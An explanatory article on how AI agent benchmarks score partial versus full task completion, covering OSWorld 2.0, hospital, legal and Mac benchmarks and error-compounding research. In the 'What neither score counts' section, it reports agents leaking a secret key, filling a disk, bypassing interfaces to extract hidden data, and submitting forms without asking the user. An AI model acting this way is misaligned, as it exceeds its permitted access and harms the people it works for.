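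The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 benchmarks, using systems that have taken several of them to work out their relative difficulty. In the usual form of such a model, a system with capability *C* has this expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

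The slope *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Fitting the model means choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores.

Suppose system A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while system B has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. If the two curves are equally steep, B ranks above A and should score about 97% on the easy benchmark. This lets the index compare systems released years apart, even if they have few tests in common.

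The index works only as far as one number can describe a system. Under its formula, a system that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all 41. But most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both. A system's position on the scale also doesn't directly show whether it has a particular weakness, such as poor memory, that might stop it from finishing a job.

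Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on individual benchmarks. If a benchmark gives credit only for fully completed tasks, the converted score at least estimates the share of its tasks that a system would complete, though not the share of a buyer's own tasks.

Getting from there to a real job takes several more steps. A company may use a product built on the model instead of the model itself, and have its staff review the output. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step doesn't automatically support the whole chain, because the studies may have tested different systems, tasks or outcomes. His example is legal-research tools whose vendors advertised that their design prevented hallucinations, or invented claims. A later evaluation found hallucinations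 on more than 17% of queries.

### When an average is good enough

The choice of mean often has very little effect on how models rank. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean left the ranking of 26 models almost unchanged, and none moved more than three places. The three categories all concern long texts, though, so a model good at one is likely to be good at the others. An average over more varied abilities may well be less stable, as the reversal between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests.

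Some evidence also suggests that one average captures most of the differences between models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used a method from intelligence research to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best separates models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single combination explained 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so an ordinary average of standardised scores would have explained almost as much.

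However, the models came out over several years, and later ones tend to be better at everything, which inflates the figure. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Both groups are small, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

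Even a very strong common factor wouldn't show that a model can finish a job. The method relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that they all lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. If every model scored zero, memory storage would contribute nothing to the common factor, but the models would still fail any job that depended on it.

The best argument for averages is that few jobs need every ability. Suppose a job requires at least 80 on each of the first four abilities and doesn't use the fifth. The model with 90, 90, 90, 90 and 10 can do it, but the model with 74 on everything can't. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum are all higher for the second model, and the arithmetic mean is the same for both.

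Artificial Analysis partly addresses this with separate indices for different professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in a field's real tasks. In finance and accounting, for example, planning and carrying out work with software tools gets 30% of the weight, and business knowledge gets 25%. This keeps irrelevant abilities from distorting the score, but an ability can be necessary even if it is rarely used. An accountant may seldom have to judge whether a transaction is legal, but a model that can't do so may be unsafe to use alone, however well it handles spreadsheets. Finding out whether a model can do the job requires either setting a minimum for each ability it needs or testing it on the whole job.

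## Benchmarks that publish both scores

Some benchmarks test whole jobs and publish both partial and strict completion scores for the same runs. Readers can then easily measure the averaging gap, but they can't tell from the scores whether the designers chose the right checks.

### A harder expense claim

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released *OSWORLD 2.0* in June 2026. In its 108 tasks, an agent has to operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots. One task, an expense claim, is much harder than the hotel bill. The agent has to read the company's policy, find the right amounts in emailed receipts and bank records, copy the employee's details from an old report and enter everything in an outdated web portal. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve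 only by asking the user, who is played by a language model.

The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and about 70% of the tasks take longer than an hour. The grader checks only the final state of the machine and the websites, so an agent can work in any order. Scripts do most of the grading. Model judges determine 11.5% of the total score, and at most half of the score on any one task.

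Two people completed each task and looked for gaps in the scoring. Several AI agents then attempted it, partly to find solutions the designers hadn't expected. The designers also searched for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route and the script tested only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass.

The original OSWorld, from 2024, marked each task only as passed or failed. The designers later added partial credit because they thought pass/fail marks were too coarse for long tasks, but they still use strict completion as their main result.

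| System in the June results | Partial score | Strict completion | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 49.1% | 13.9% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 41.5% | 8.3% | 36% |
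| MiniMax M3, single actions | 22.3% | 4.6% | 19% |

An agent with batched actions can do several things, such as clicking a field and typing in it, before it looks at the screen again. The last column uses the formula for unfinished tasks, (m − s)/(1 − s).

Claude Opus 4.8 also passes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, an edition of the older benchmark that XLANG Lab presented in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Both 83.5% and 20.6% are strict completion rates, so the difference between them comes from the tasks, not from averaging. A typical task in the older benchmark takes a person about two minutes. The new tasks are roughly 48 times as long and more often require the agent to carry information from one application to another. The averaging gap for Opus 4.8 is the 34 points between 54.8% and 20.6%.

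But the new tasks aren't just 48 old ones in a row. An agent that passed each of 48 independent short tasks 83.5% of the time would pass all 48 about once in 6,000 attempts.

### When the ranking changes

GPT-5.5's partial score is less than a point higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7 with batched actions, but Opus 4.7 completes about six more of the 108 tasks under strict scoring. Two systems with practically the same partial score can therefore differ noticeably in how many tasks a user could consider done. The six-task difference could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that either model is better at finishing tasks.

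Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial score with single actions (49.1%) as with batched actions (48.9%), but it finished 13.9% of tasks with single actions and 18.2% with batched actions. Batching may help the model finish tasks, which the partial score alone would not show, although the difference is only about five tasks.

The formula for unfinished tasks gives 42% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.7 with batched actions. GPT-5.5's lead on these tasks therefore makes up for what it loses on finished ones. With single actions, Opus 4.7 reaches 41%, so the two models look almost identical on unfinished tasks.

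The average score includes tasks on which the agent made no progress. The designers' analysis of individual runs found that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. Excluding both these and the finished tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged about 54% and Opus 4.7, in its single-action run, about 64%. GPT-5.5 earns some credit on more tasks, but Opus 4.7 gets further on the ones where it earns any. A model that often scores zero probably needs different work from one that often stops halfway, but developers can't tell from either headline score which problem a model has.

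The choice of score also changes which model looks cheapest. An attempt cost about $26 with GPT-5.5, $34 with Opus 4.7 using batched actions and $72 with Opus 4.8. Dividing by the strict completion rate gives a cost per finished task of about $196, $185 and $351 respectively. GPT-5.5 is the cheapest per attempt and per point of partial credit, but Opus 4.7 is slightly cheaper per finished task. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which may exceed the cost of the attempts themselves for a model that finishes one task in five.

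### Longer tasks and longer runs

Strict completion falls sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any that take longer. Partial scores stayed high on the longest workflows.

A decline is expected when one missed check fails the whole task. But dividing the 108 tasks by length leaves few in each group, so zero finished tasks in the longest group doesn't mean these models could never finish one.

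Tasks that take a person little time can also be hard for models. The designers compared their estimates of human working time with the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks estimated to take a person under half an hour, the models averaged more than 70% on only 11%, and less than 30% on 44%. Some of these tasks require actions that people do without thinking, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen. The agent misses the close button because the button moves during the few seconds the agent spends deciding to click it.

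Giving the agents more time or computation often raises the partial score without producing more finished work. The designers make the stronger claim that extra inference (computation while the model works) "buys partial credit, not completion". One of the comparisons behind this claim doesn't support it very well. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was 5 points higher, while its strict completion was nearly 8 points higher. These are also different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of computation.

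Comparisons within one model are better evidence than comparisons between models. On the public leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0*, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the number of tasks it finished fell from ten to nine. Raising GPT-5.5's step limit from 150 to 500 increased its partial score from 46.7% to 49.5%, but it still finished 13% of tasks.

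Claude Opus 4.7 with single actions shows where extra steps do help.

| Maximum steps | Partial score | Strict completion | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20.3% | 4.6% | 5 |
| 300 | 39.8% | 13.0% | 14 |
| 500 | 49.1% | 13.9% | 15 |

The first 150 extra steps nearly tripled the number of finished tasks, presumably because the model had been running out of time. The next 200 raised the partial score by another nine points but added only one finished task, so these later steps mostly helped the model pass more checks on tasks it still failed.

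### Why the agents stopped short

The designers read the agents' runs to find out what went wrong. They concluded that the agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, and that they failed more often because they lost track of something they had been told or should have looked up.

In a purchasing task, for example, new chat messages change the budget and the approved suppliers while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one manager's approval for a purchase. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence correctly over a long run but submitted the form with errors in the daily allowance and the attachments.

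Failures like these leave the partial score high. Someone who processes purchases might add the missing approval and accept the spreadsheet, or might never notice that the approval was missing.

Other failures came from technical material that the agents only half understood. In one task, agents had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. Their brackets looked plausible but had the wrong geometry, so they couldn't be used in place of the right one, no matter how many of their features were correct.

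Some agents guessed when they should have asked the user. For example, one visa application in the benchmark requires financial evidence that is missing from the files, and the weaker agents submitted the application without it.

The agents also spent little effort correcting mistakes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of activity for every model the designers analysed. The designers expect large gains from more self-checking, but their analysis is descriptive. It covers one run per model and doesn't test whether an otherwise identical agent would finish more tasks if it checked its work more often.

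A common error in diagnosing these failures is to blame a difficulty that the agent never reached. For example, an agent that fails a task with changing instructions may have failed before any of the changes arrived. For three models, the analysis therefore recorded whether each agent reached the difficulty and whether that difficulty caused the failure. The agents were weakest where they had to infer information that the instructions left unstated, keep track of many items, or decide which of two conflicting records was current.

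### Which score reaches the headline

Organisations that report results on this benchmark lead with different scores. Epoch AI charts strict completion and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. The benchmark's own leaderboard shows both and ranks by strict completion. Steel.dev, which collects published results for AI agents, ranks by partial score, arguing that this separates systems far better when strict completion is low. That is a reasonable way to rank systems, but a reader who sees only the headline score may mistake it for the share of jobs completed.

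OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the September 2026 model, gives only the partial score. Astra scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results table labels these figures as partial scores on the offline set, the part of the benchmark that works without internet access. The main text omits the label and describes Astra as "scoring 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task", so a reader could easily think Astra finished 72.6% of tasks.

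Other models' results allow a rough estimate of the missing figure. On various versions of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and several recent Claude models averaged between 49% and 62% on the tasks they didn't finish. If Astra did equally well on its unfinished tasks, it finished between 28% and 47% of the total. Astra may be unusual, but the width of the range shows how much OpenAI left out. An agent that finishes 47% of its tasks could be worth trying on work where failures do little harm, while one that finishes 28% leaves more than twice as many tasks unfinished as it completes.

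Anthropic publishes both scores in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and a strict completion rate of 41.7%, so it averaged about 62% on the tasks it didn't finish. Both figures average five runs of each task, so the share of tasks the model finishes every time may well be lower than 41.7%.

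The same system card doesn't give both figures for every benchmark. GDP.pdf tests models with questions about long documents, and Artificial Analysis counts only complete answers. Anthropic instead reports the average share of criteria met and explicitly leaves out the strict pass rate. Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the criteria on average without tools, but this average doesn't show how many of the 100 questions it answered completely.

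### Different editions of the same test

Astra's 72.6% and Fable 5.1's 77.9% come from different versions of the test. OpenAI used the offline set of the August release. Anthropic used the August release with the designers' later corrections, plus fixes to task setup and grading that it had reported to the designers. Anthropic warns that its results aren't directly comparable with those from earlier releases, and OpenAI notes that its table leaves out the results from Anthropic's modified version.

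The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much this can matter.

| Source of the Claude Opus 5 result | Partial score | Strict completion |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, higher run | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Anthropic's run with its fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI's table, offline set | 70.2% | not given |
| Leaderboard, lower run | 68.3% | 31.4% |

Both leaderboard rows list the model at maximum effort with batched actions, but neither lists the benchmark release used. Their strict completion rates differ by 13 points, more than the difference between Opus 5's lower result and the 20.6% that led the benchmark in June. Without knowing the release, nobody can tell how much of the 13 points comes from changed tasks, changed grading or luck.

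Repairing a benchmark can change strict completion much more than the partial score. If one of a task's 27 equally weighted checks is impossible to pass, a flawless agent still gets 96% partial credit but always fails strict completion. Correcting the check raises the agent's partial score on that task by 4 points and its strict completion by 100. Some of the averaging gap may therefore disappear when designers fix their checks, even if the agents don't improve.

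Scores are safer to compare when one organisation ran all the tests. Anthropic reran its older models under the same conditions as Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had a partial score of 72.9% and finished 36.1% of tasks, Opus 5 reached 75.4% and 39.6%, and Fable 5.1 reached 77.9% and 41.7%. Both scores rank the three models in the same order. Anthropic's safeguards stopped the two Fable models on some tasks, which then counted as zero, so the Fable scores may understate what those models can do.

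Despite the uncertainty about releases, agents have clearly improved since June. The lower of Opus 5's two leaderboard results is about 1.5 times the best strict completion rate in the original paper. Newer agents also get further on the tasks they fail. Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on these tasks, while the Opus 5 runs that published both scores averaged between 54% and 60%.

### Law, hospital paperwork and Macs

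Publishing both scores for computer tasks is fairly new. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 earlier benchmarks for AI agents and found only three that grade several checks within a task. The oldest is TheAgentCompany, from 2024, which has 175 tasks. Benchmarks for other kinds of work now allow a wider comparison.

| Benchmark and system | Checks per task | Partial score | Strict completion |
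|---|---|---|---|
| MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw | 4 on average | 75.0% | 63.6% |
| MacAgentBench, GPT-5.4 | 4 on average | 64.1% | 48.6% |
| HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 | 13 on average | 82.8% | 26.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 on average | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56 (median) | 90.8% | 19.1% |

The two scores are closest where tasks have about four checks and furthest apart where they have about 56. But the gap is larger for hospital paperwork than for *OSWORLD 2.0*, which has twice as many checks. The benchmarks also differ in their models, tasks and graders, so the table can't show how much the number of checks affects the gap.

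#### Legal documents

The Legal Agent Benchmark comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Each task is a short request, like one a law firm partner might send to a junior colleague, along with emails, spreadsheets and other documents. A model judge compares the document that the AI system produces with criteria that experts wrote. Harvey counts the task as a success only if the document meets every criterion.

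Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 1,235 of these tasks. The model met 90.8% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 19.1% of tasks. At that rate, it would miss about five criteria on a typical task with 56. These could be anything from a few cross-references to a deadline that would lose the case if missed.

Artificial Analysis ran the model on another 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. There it met a larger share of the criteria (93.3%) but passed a smaller share of the tasks completely (16.7%). This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks, the software around the model and the effort setting were different, but it shows that a higher partial score on one set of legal tasks doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of complete passes.

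#### Hospital paperwork

*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the paperwork that American hospitals exchange with insurers and suppliers. An agent might have to request approval for a treatment, contest a refused payment or order equipment for a patient. The benchmark has 135 tasks and 1,698 checks. Agents work in simulated versions of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service.

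Claude Opus 4.6 finished the most tasks (36.3%), while GPT-5.4 passed the largest share of checks (82.8%). Each used its own developer's software for operating a computer. The results for the three kinds of paperwork imply that Opus 4.6 finished 49 of the 135 tasks and GPT-5.4 finished 36. This reversal in ranking is larger than the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, although the 13-task difference could still be partly due to chance.

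The kinds of checks each model passed suggest an explanation. GPT-5.4 passed 84% of the checks on writing notes in the patient's record, against 74% for Opus 4.6. Notes account for 515 of the 1,698 checks, more than any other kind, so this lead raises GPT-5.4's average a lot. Opus 4.6 passed 71% of the checks on decisive actions, such as submitting the form or sending the fax, against 66% for GPT-5.4. Only 200 checks cover these actions, but nearly every task has at least one. A model that writes excellent notes about a request but never sends it can still leave the patient without treatment.

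Agents had a similar problem with documents. Every equipment order requires the agent to transfer a file, for instance by downloading a doctor's notes and attaching them to a fax. Bedi and colleagues found that agents often avoided doing this even though they had the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 69% of the document checks across the whole benchmark but finished none of the 15 equipment orders. Opus 4.6 also finished none with the researchers' general-purpose software, but it finished 11 with Anthropic's software. Its score on these tasks therefore depended heavily on the software around it.

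Some of the weakness may come from unfamiliar procedures. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, on successful runs of 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35. Its strict completion rate rose by 23 percentage points to 40%. The agents in that experiment received a structured description of each page instead of a screenshot, so the 40% isn't comparable with the 36.3% above. The gain is large, but 35 tasks are too few to measure it precisely, and all the tasks come from the same four imitation systems.

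#### Work on a Mac

*MacAgentBench* has 676 tasks on Apple computers, of which 140 involve more than one application and have separate checks. In one of these, the agent must create a calendar and add three events, with a check for each of the four steps. With so few checks, a model can have a modest partial score and still finish many tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 64.1% of checks and finished 48.6% of tasks. On the tasks it didn't finish, it passed an average of about 30% of the checks, so most of its partial score came from tasks it finished.

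Opus 4.6 passed 75.0% of checks and finished 63.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, a program that gives a model access to files, commands and ready-made instructions for common jobs. Without OpenClaw, it passed 31.4% of checks and finished 20.7% of tasks. GPT-5.4 did better on both scores without OpenClaw.

Fu and colleagues also show that partial scores can distinguish models when strict completion is very low. Two versions of UI-TARS, a model built to operate computers, each finished 1.4% of the tasks, or about two of the 140. The larger version passed 12.9% of the checks and the smaller one 8.9%.

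But an agent can earn some of that credit by doing nothing. InternVL3.5, another model, couldn't produce commands in the format OpenClaw requires, so it was unusable there. It still scored 4.9%, because some checks confirm only that the agent hasn't damaged existing files or added a wrong label. Subtracting those 4.9 points from the two UI-TARS scores leaves 8 points for the larger version and 4 for the smaller one. The partial scores put the two versions in the right order but overstated how much each had done.

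The sample is also smaller than it looks. Fu and colleagues made the 140 tasks from only 35 originals, changing names, dates and wording to produce four versions of each. A model that can't handle one original will probably fail all four versions.

### What neither score counts

Neither score can reveal a coverage gap, because both depend on the same list of checks. *OSWORLD 2.0* found several problems outside that list by also looking for side effects. One agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site as instructed, but exposed a secret access key that the project contained. In another task, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, filling the disk. The benchmark reports these problems separately from task completion, so a strict pass doesn't guarantee that the agent caused no harm.

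GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks, and on about 14% they extracted information that the application hides from users. Many employers might care a great deal if an agent bypassed the controls that apply to their staff, even if they wouldn't otherwise care how it entered a date in a form.

The checks can also be too strict. A user may not mind a slightly wrong file name, but if a check requires the exact name, an otherwise finished task can count as a failure. The strict completion score would then understate how much of the agent's work people could use, and the partial score might be more accurate. Comparing the two scores can't show which better matches a user's judgement, because neither measures it.

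For independent evidence, Bedi and colleagues had two specialists in hospital billing review 40 of their tasks. The specialists thought the tasks were broadly sound, but found that those about refused payments were missing requirements, including rules about where to send a case and checks on whether the patient was eligible. The researchers corrected these tasks and made the same changes to related ones. Before the corrections, an agent could have sent a case to the wrong department and still passed every check.

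## Experiments on combining sub-skills

When an agent passes most of a task's checks but still fails the task, separate mistakes may have added up, or the agent may have trouble combining skills it can use separately. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by testing the skills alone and then together. A system that succeeds 80% of the time at each of two unrelated skills should finish 64% of the tasks that need both, so only a result well below 64% would suggest that it has trouble combining them.

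### Questions with two steps

To answer what year the director of *Jaws* was born, a model needs two facts, that Steven Spielberg directed the film and that he was born in 1946. Some models answer correctly when asked for each fact separately but still get the combined question wrong. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Press and colleagues formalised this failure as the *compositionality gap*.

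Suppose a model attempts 100 such questions and answers both sub-questions correctly for 80 of them. If it gets the combined question wrong in 12 of those 80 cases, the gap is 15%. This calculation excludes the other 20 questions, so the gap can't come from facts the model doesn't know, but it can come from inconsistent recall. A model that recalls Spielberg's birth year nine times out of ten may get it right in the separate question and wrong in the combined one.

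Inconsistency is probably only part of the explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes earlier experiments that traced the computation inside models. In those experiments, models often retrieved the linking fact (here, Spielberg's name) but didn't use it in the later layers, where they should have looked up the year.

More recent work also finds this gap. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested two-step questions in several languages and found failure rates of up to 18% even though the models had answered the sub-questions correctly. Results vary a lot between subjects and settings, so 18% isn't a general rate.

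### Scientific programs

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to much harder work. The benchmark has 80 research problems from fields such as physics, chemistry and biology, and divides each into a chain of short programs. A model solves a whole problem only if every program in the chain passes its tests.

For two years, the benchmark results looked like strong evidence that models couldn't combine the parts of a task. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve recent models solved 45–60% of the benchmark's subproblems but only 9–27% of its whole problems.

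Much of this gap came from mistakes in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues had experts review all 65 problems in the test set and found 263 defects, 192 of which could make the grader reject a correct solution. In one problem, two sign conventions were equally valid and the instructions mentioned neither, but the grader accepted only one. The reviewers dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected defects in 63 of the other 64. The same models then solved 84–98% of subproblems and 69–92% of whole problems.

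| Model | Subproblems, original | Whole problems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Whole problems, corrected | Corrected, if subproblems were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 23.4% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 20.3% | 95.1% | 90.6% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 25.0% | 92.3% | 78.1% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 15.6% | 84.3% | 70.3% | 46% |

The last column shows the subproblem score raised to the power of 4.5, the average number of subproblems in a chain. Ten of the twelve models solved clearly more whole problems than this figure predicts, and the other two solved almost exactly as many. The corrected benchmark therefore gives no sign that combining the steps is harder than doing each one.

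This may not be a very demanding test of combination, however. When a model writes one program, it can call correct reference versions of the earlier ones, so its own programs don't have to work together. The corrections also made some instructions clearer, so part of the improvement comes from a better-specified task.

Models also depended heavily on the expert explanations that accompany each step. Without them, GPT-5.5's score fell from 95.1% to 82.6% on subproblems and from 90.6% to 65.6% on whole problems. In a problem about tiny particles held in place by light, three models had to reconstruct a long derivation themselves and got three incompatible formulas. One formula left out the trap's stiffness, another doubled it, and the third left out the particles' effect on one another's frequencies.

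### Keeping a running total

Research problems require knowledge, planning and careful execution at once. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution with a task so simple that small models can do a single step almost perfectly. Each model got a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

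If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that is 90% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress appear to be slowing when the length of task that models can finish is still growing quickly.

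The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to give each total without first writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

The formula fails here because the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, rather than staying constant. The drop wasn't just old mistakes carrying forward in the running total, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

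To find the cause, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy on turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the record explained part of the decline. When they inserted more errors, accuracy on turn 100 fell further. They call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from how models learn. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may be more likely to make a mistake when the record is already full of them.

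This is unusually good evidence about a cause because the researchers changed the errors and kept the task the same. Larger models lasted for more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning. But models that reason in writing before they answer didn't become less accurate after earlier mistakes, and they could complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

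Most leading agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may explain fewer of their failures than it would have in 2025. Adding numbers is also very different from filing an expense claim, where one wrong belief about company policy can affect many later decisions.

### Half-lives and changing risk

Sinha and colleagues' models became more likely to fail with every turn, but another line of work began by assuming that the risk stays the same. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human work. Survival analysts call this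 risk the *hazard*. If it is constant, then for a task of length *t* and an agent with half-life *T*,

success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would finish half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had tested, succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The second length is about a quarter of the first instead of the predicted third, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data.

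The constant-hazard curve fitted some models better than METR's own curve did and others worse, although Ord didn't compare them formally. It fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better than models at repairing mistakes, but the data also combine people of different abilities, which would have the same effect on the curve.

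Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make the risk of failure seem to fall as a task goes on, even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 160 minutes. The agent succeeds on 73% of tasks that take a person 10 minutes. If all tasks shared one half-life, that would imply 8% success at 80 minutes, but the actual rate is 36%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

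Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents' risk of failure probably declines during a task. Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this, because the same curve can arise from falling, constant or rising risk, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

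Zhao's solution is to compare repeated short runs with a single long one. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a 10-minute task as on one run of a 20-minute task. In the example above, both chances are 58%. If risk rose during a task, the agent would do better on the two short runs than on the long one, and if risk fell, it would do worse.

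In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older release, the results pointed to rising risk. But in the newer release, when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. If long tasks are harder per minute, the results would also look like rising risk.

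METR's data are therefore roughly consistent with Ord's half-life model, but they can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by lengthening the same task, and found that the risk of failure at each step rose for models that answered without reasoning first. Assuming a constant hazard is still useful for rough estimates, but the evidence is much too weak to justify using it to extrapolate from a 50% horizon to 99% reliability.

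### A robot that has to remember and act

Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, comes closest to testing two skills separately and then together. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the tasks into three groups of ten. "Mind" tasks require the robot to remember things but involve only simple movements. "Act" tasks specify what to do but require precision or good timing. "Mind2Act" tasks require both skills. In one of these, the robot has to add ingredients in an order it saw earlier and turn down the heat when the pot reaches the right temperature.

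GPT-6 Astra, the best system, succeeded on 52.7% of attempts at Mind tasks and 39.0% of attempts at Act tasks. If a combined task required one independent success of each kind, Astra would succeed 20.5% of the time. It succeeded on 12.0% of attempts at combined tasks (36 of 300). The 95% confidence interval is 8.8% to 16.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

Huang and colleagues present combining thought and action as the main open problem. The 8.5-point shortfall is weak evidence for this, because the combined tasks differ from the Mind and Act tasks and are much longer. Recorded demonstrations average 100 seconds for combined tasks, 59 for Mind tasks and 24 for Act tasks. A longer task may well require several successes in both thought and action, which would lower the expected score even if systems had no trouble combining the two.

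Other results show that the product of sub-skill success rates is an unreliable prediction of success on the whole task. Astra assembled meals from a conveyor belt on 60% of attempts. It succeeded 43% of the time on a similar task about remembering meal orders and 77% of the time on another about picking objects off a conveyor, and the product of those rates is only 33%. Another system, π0.5, succeeded on 3.6% of combined tasks, compared with a predicted 0.4%, mainly because it could do the easiest versions with a practised movement and very little memory.

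Most of Astra's attempts also failed too early to test coordination. Its average partial score on the combined tasks was 13.3 out of 100, barely above its success rate, so it scored almost nothing on the attempts it failed. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, by contrast, agents often got a long way into tasks they didn't finish.

For each failed attempt, Huang and colleagues looked for the first mistake from which it never recovered, using automatic rules, a model judge and human reviewers. Across all three groups of tasks, they attributed 55% of Astra's failures to physical execution, 30% to perception or reasoning, and only 7% to a failure to use the result of one action in choosing the next. The last figure may be too low, because a robot that drops the first ingredient fails before it could make a mistake in coordinating the remaining steps.

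### Which causes have support

Compounding error is the best-supported explanation. Ordinary mistakes on individual steps are enough to explain the remaining gap on the corrected *SciCode*, and Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows that one mistake can also make the next more likely.

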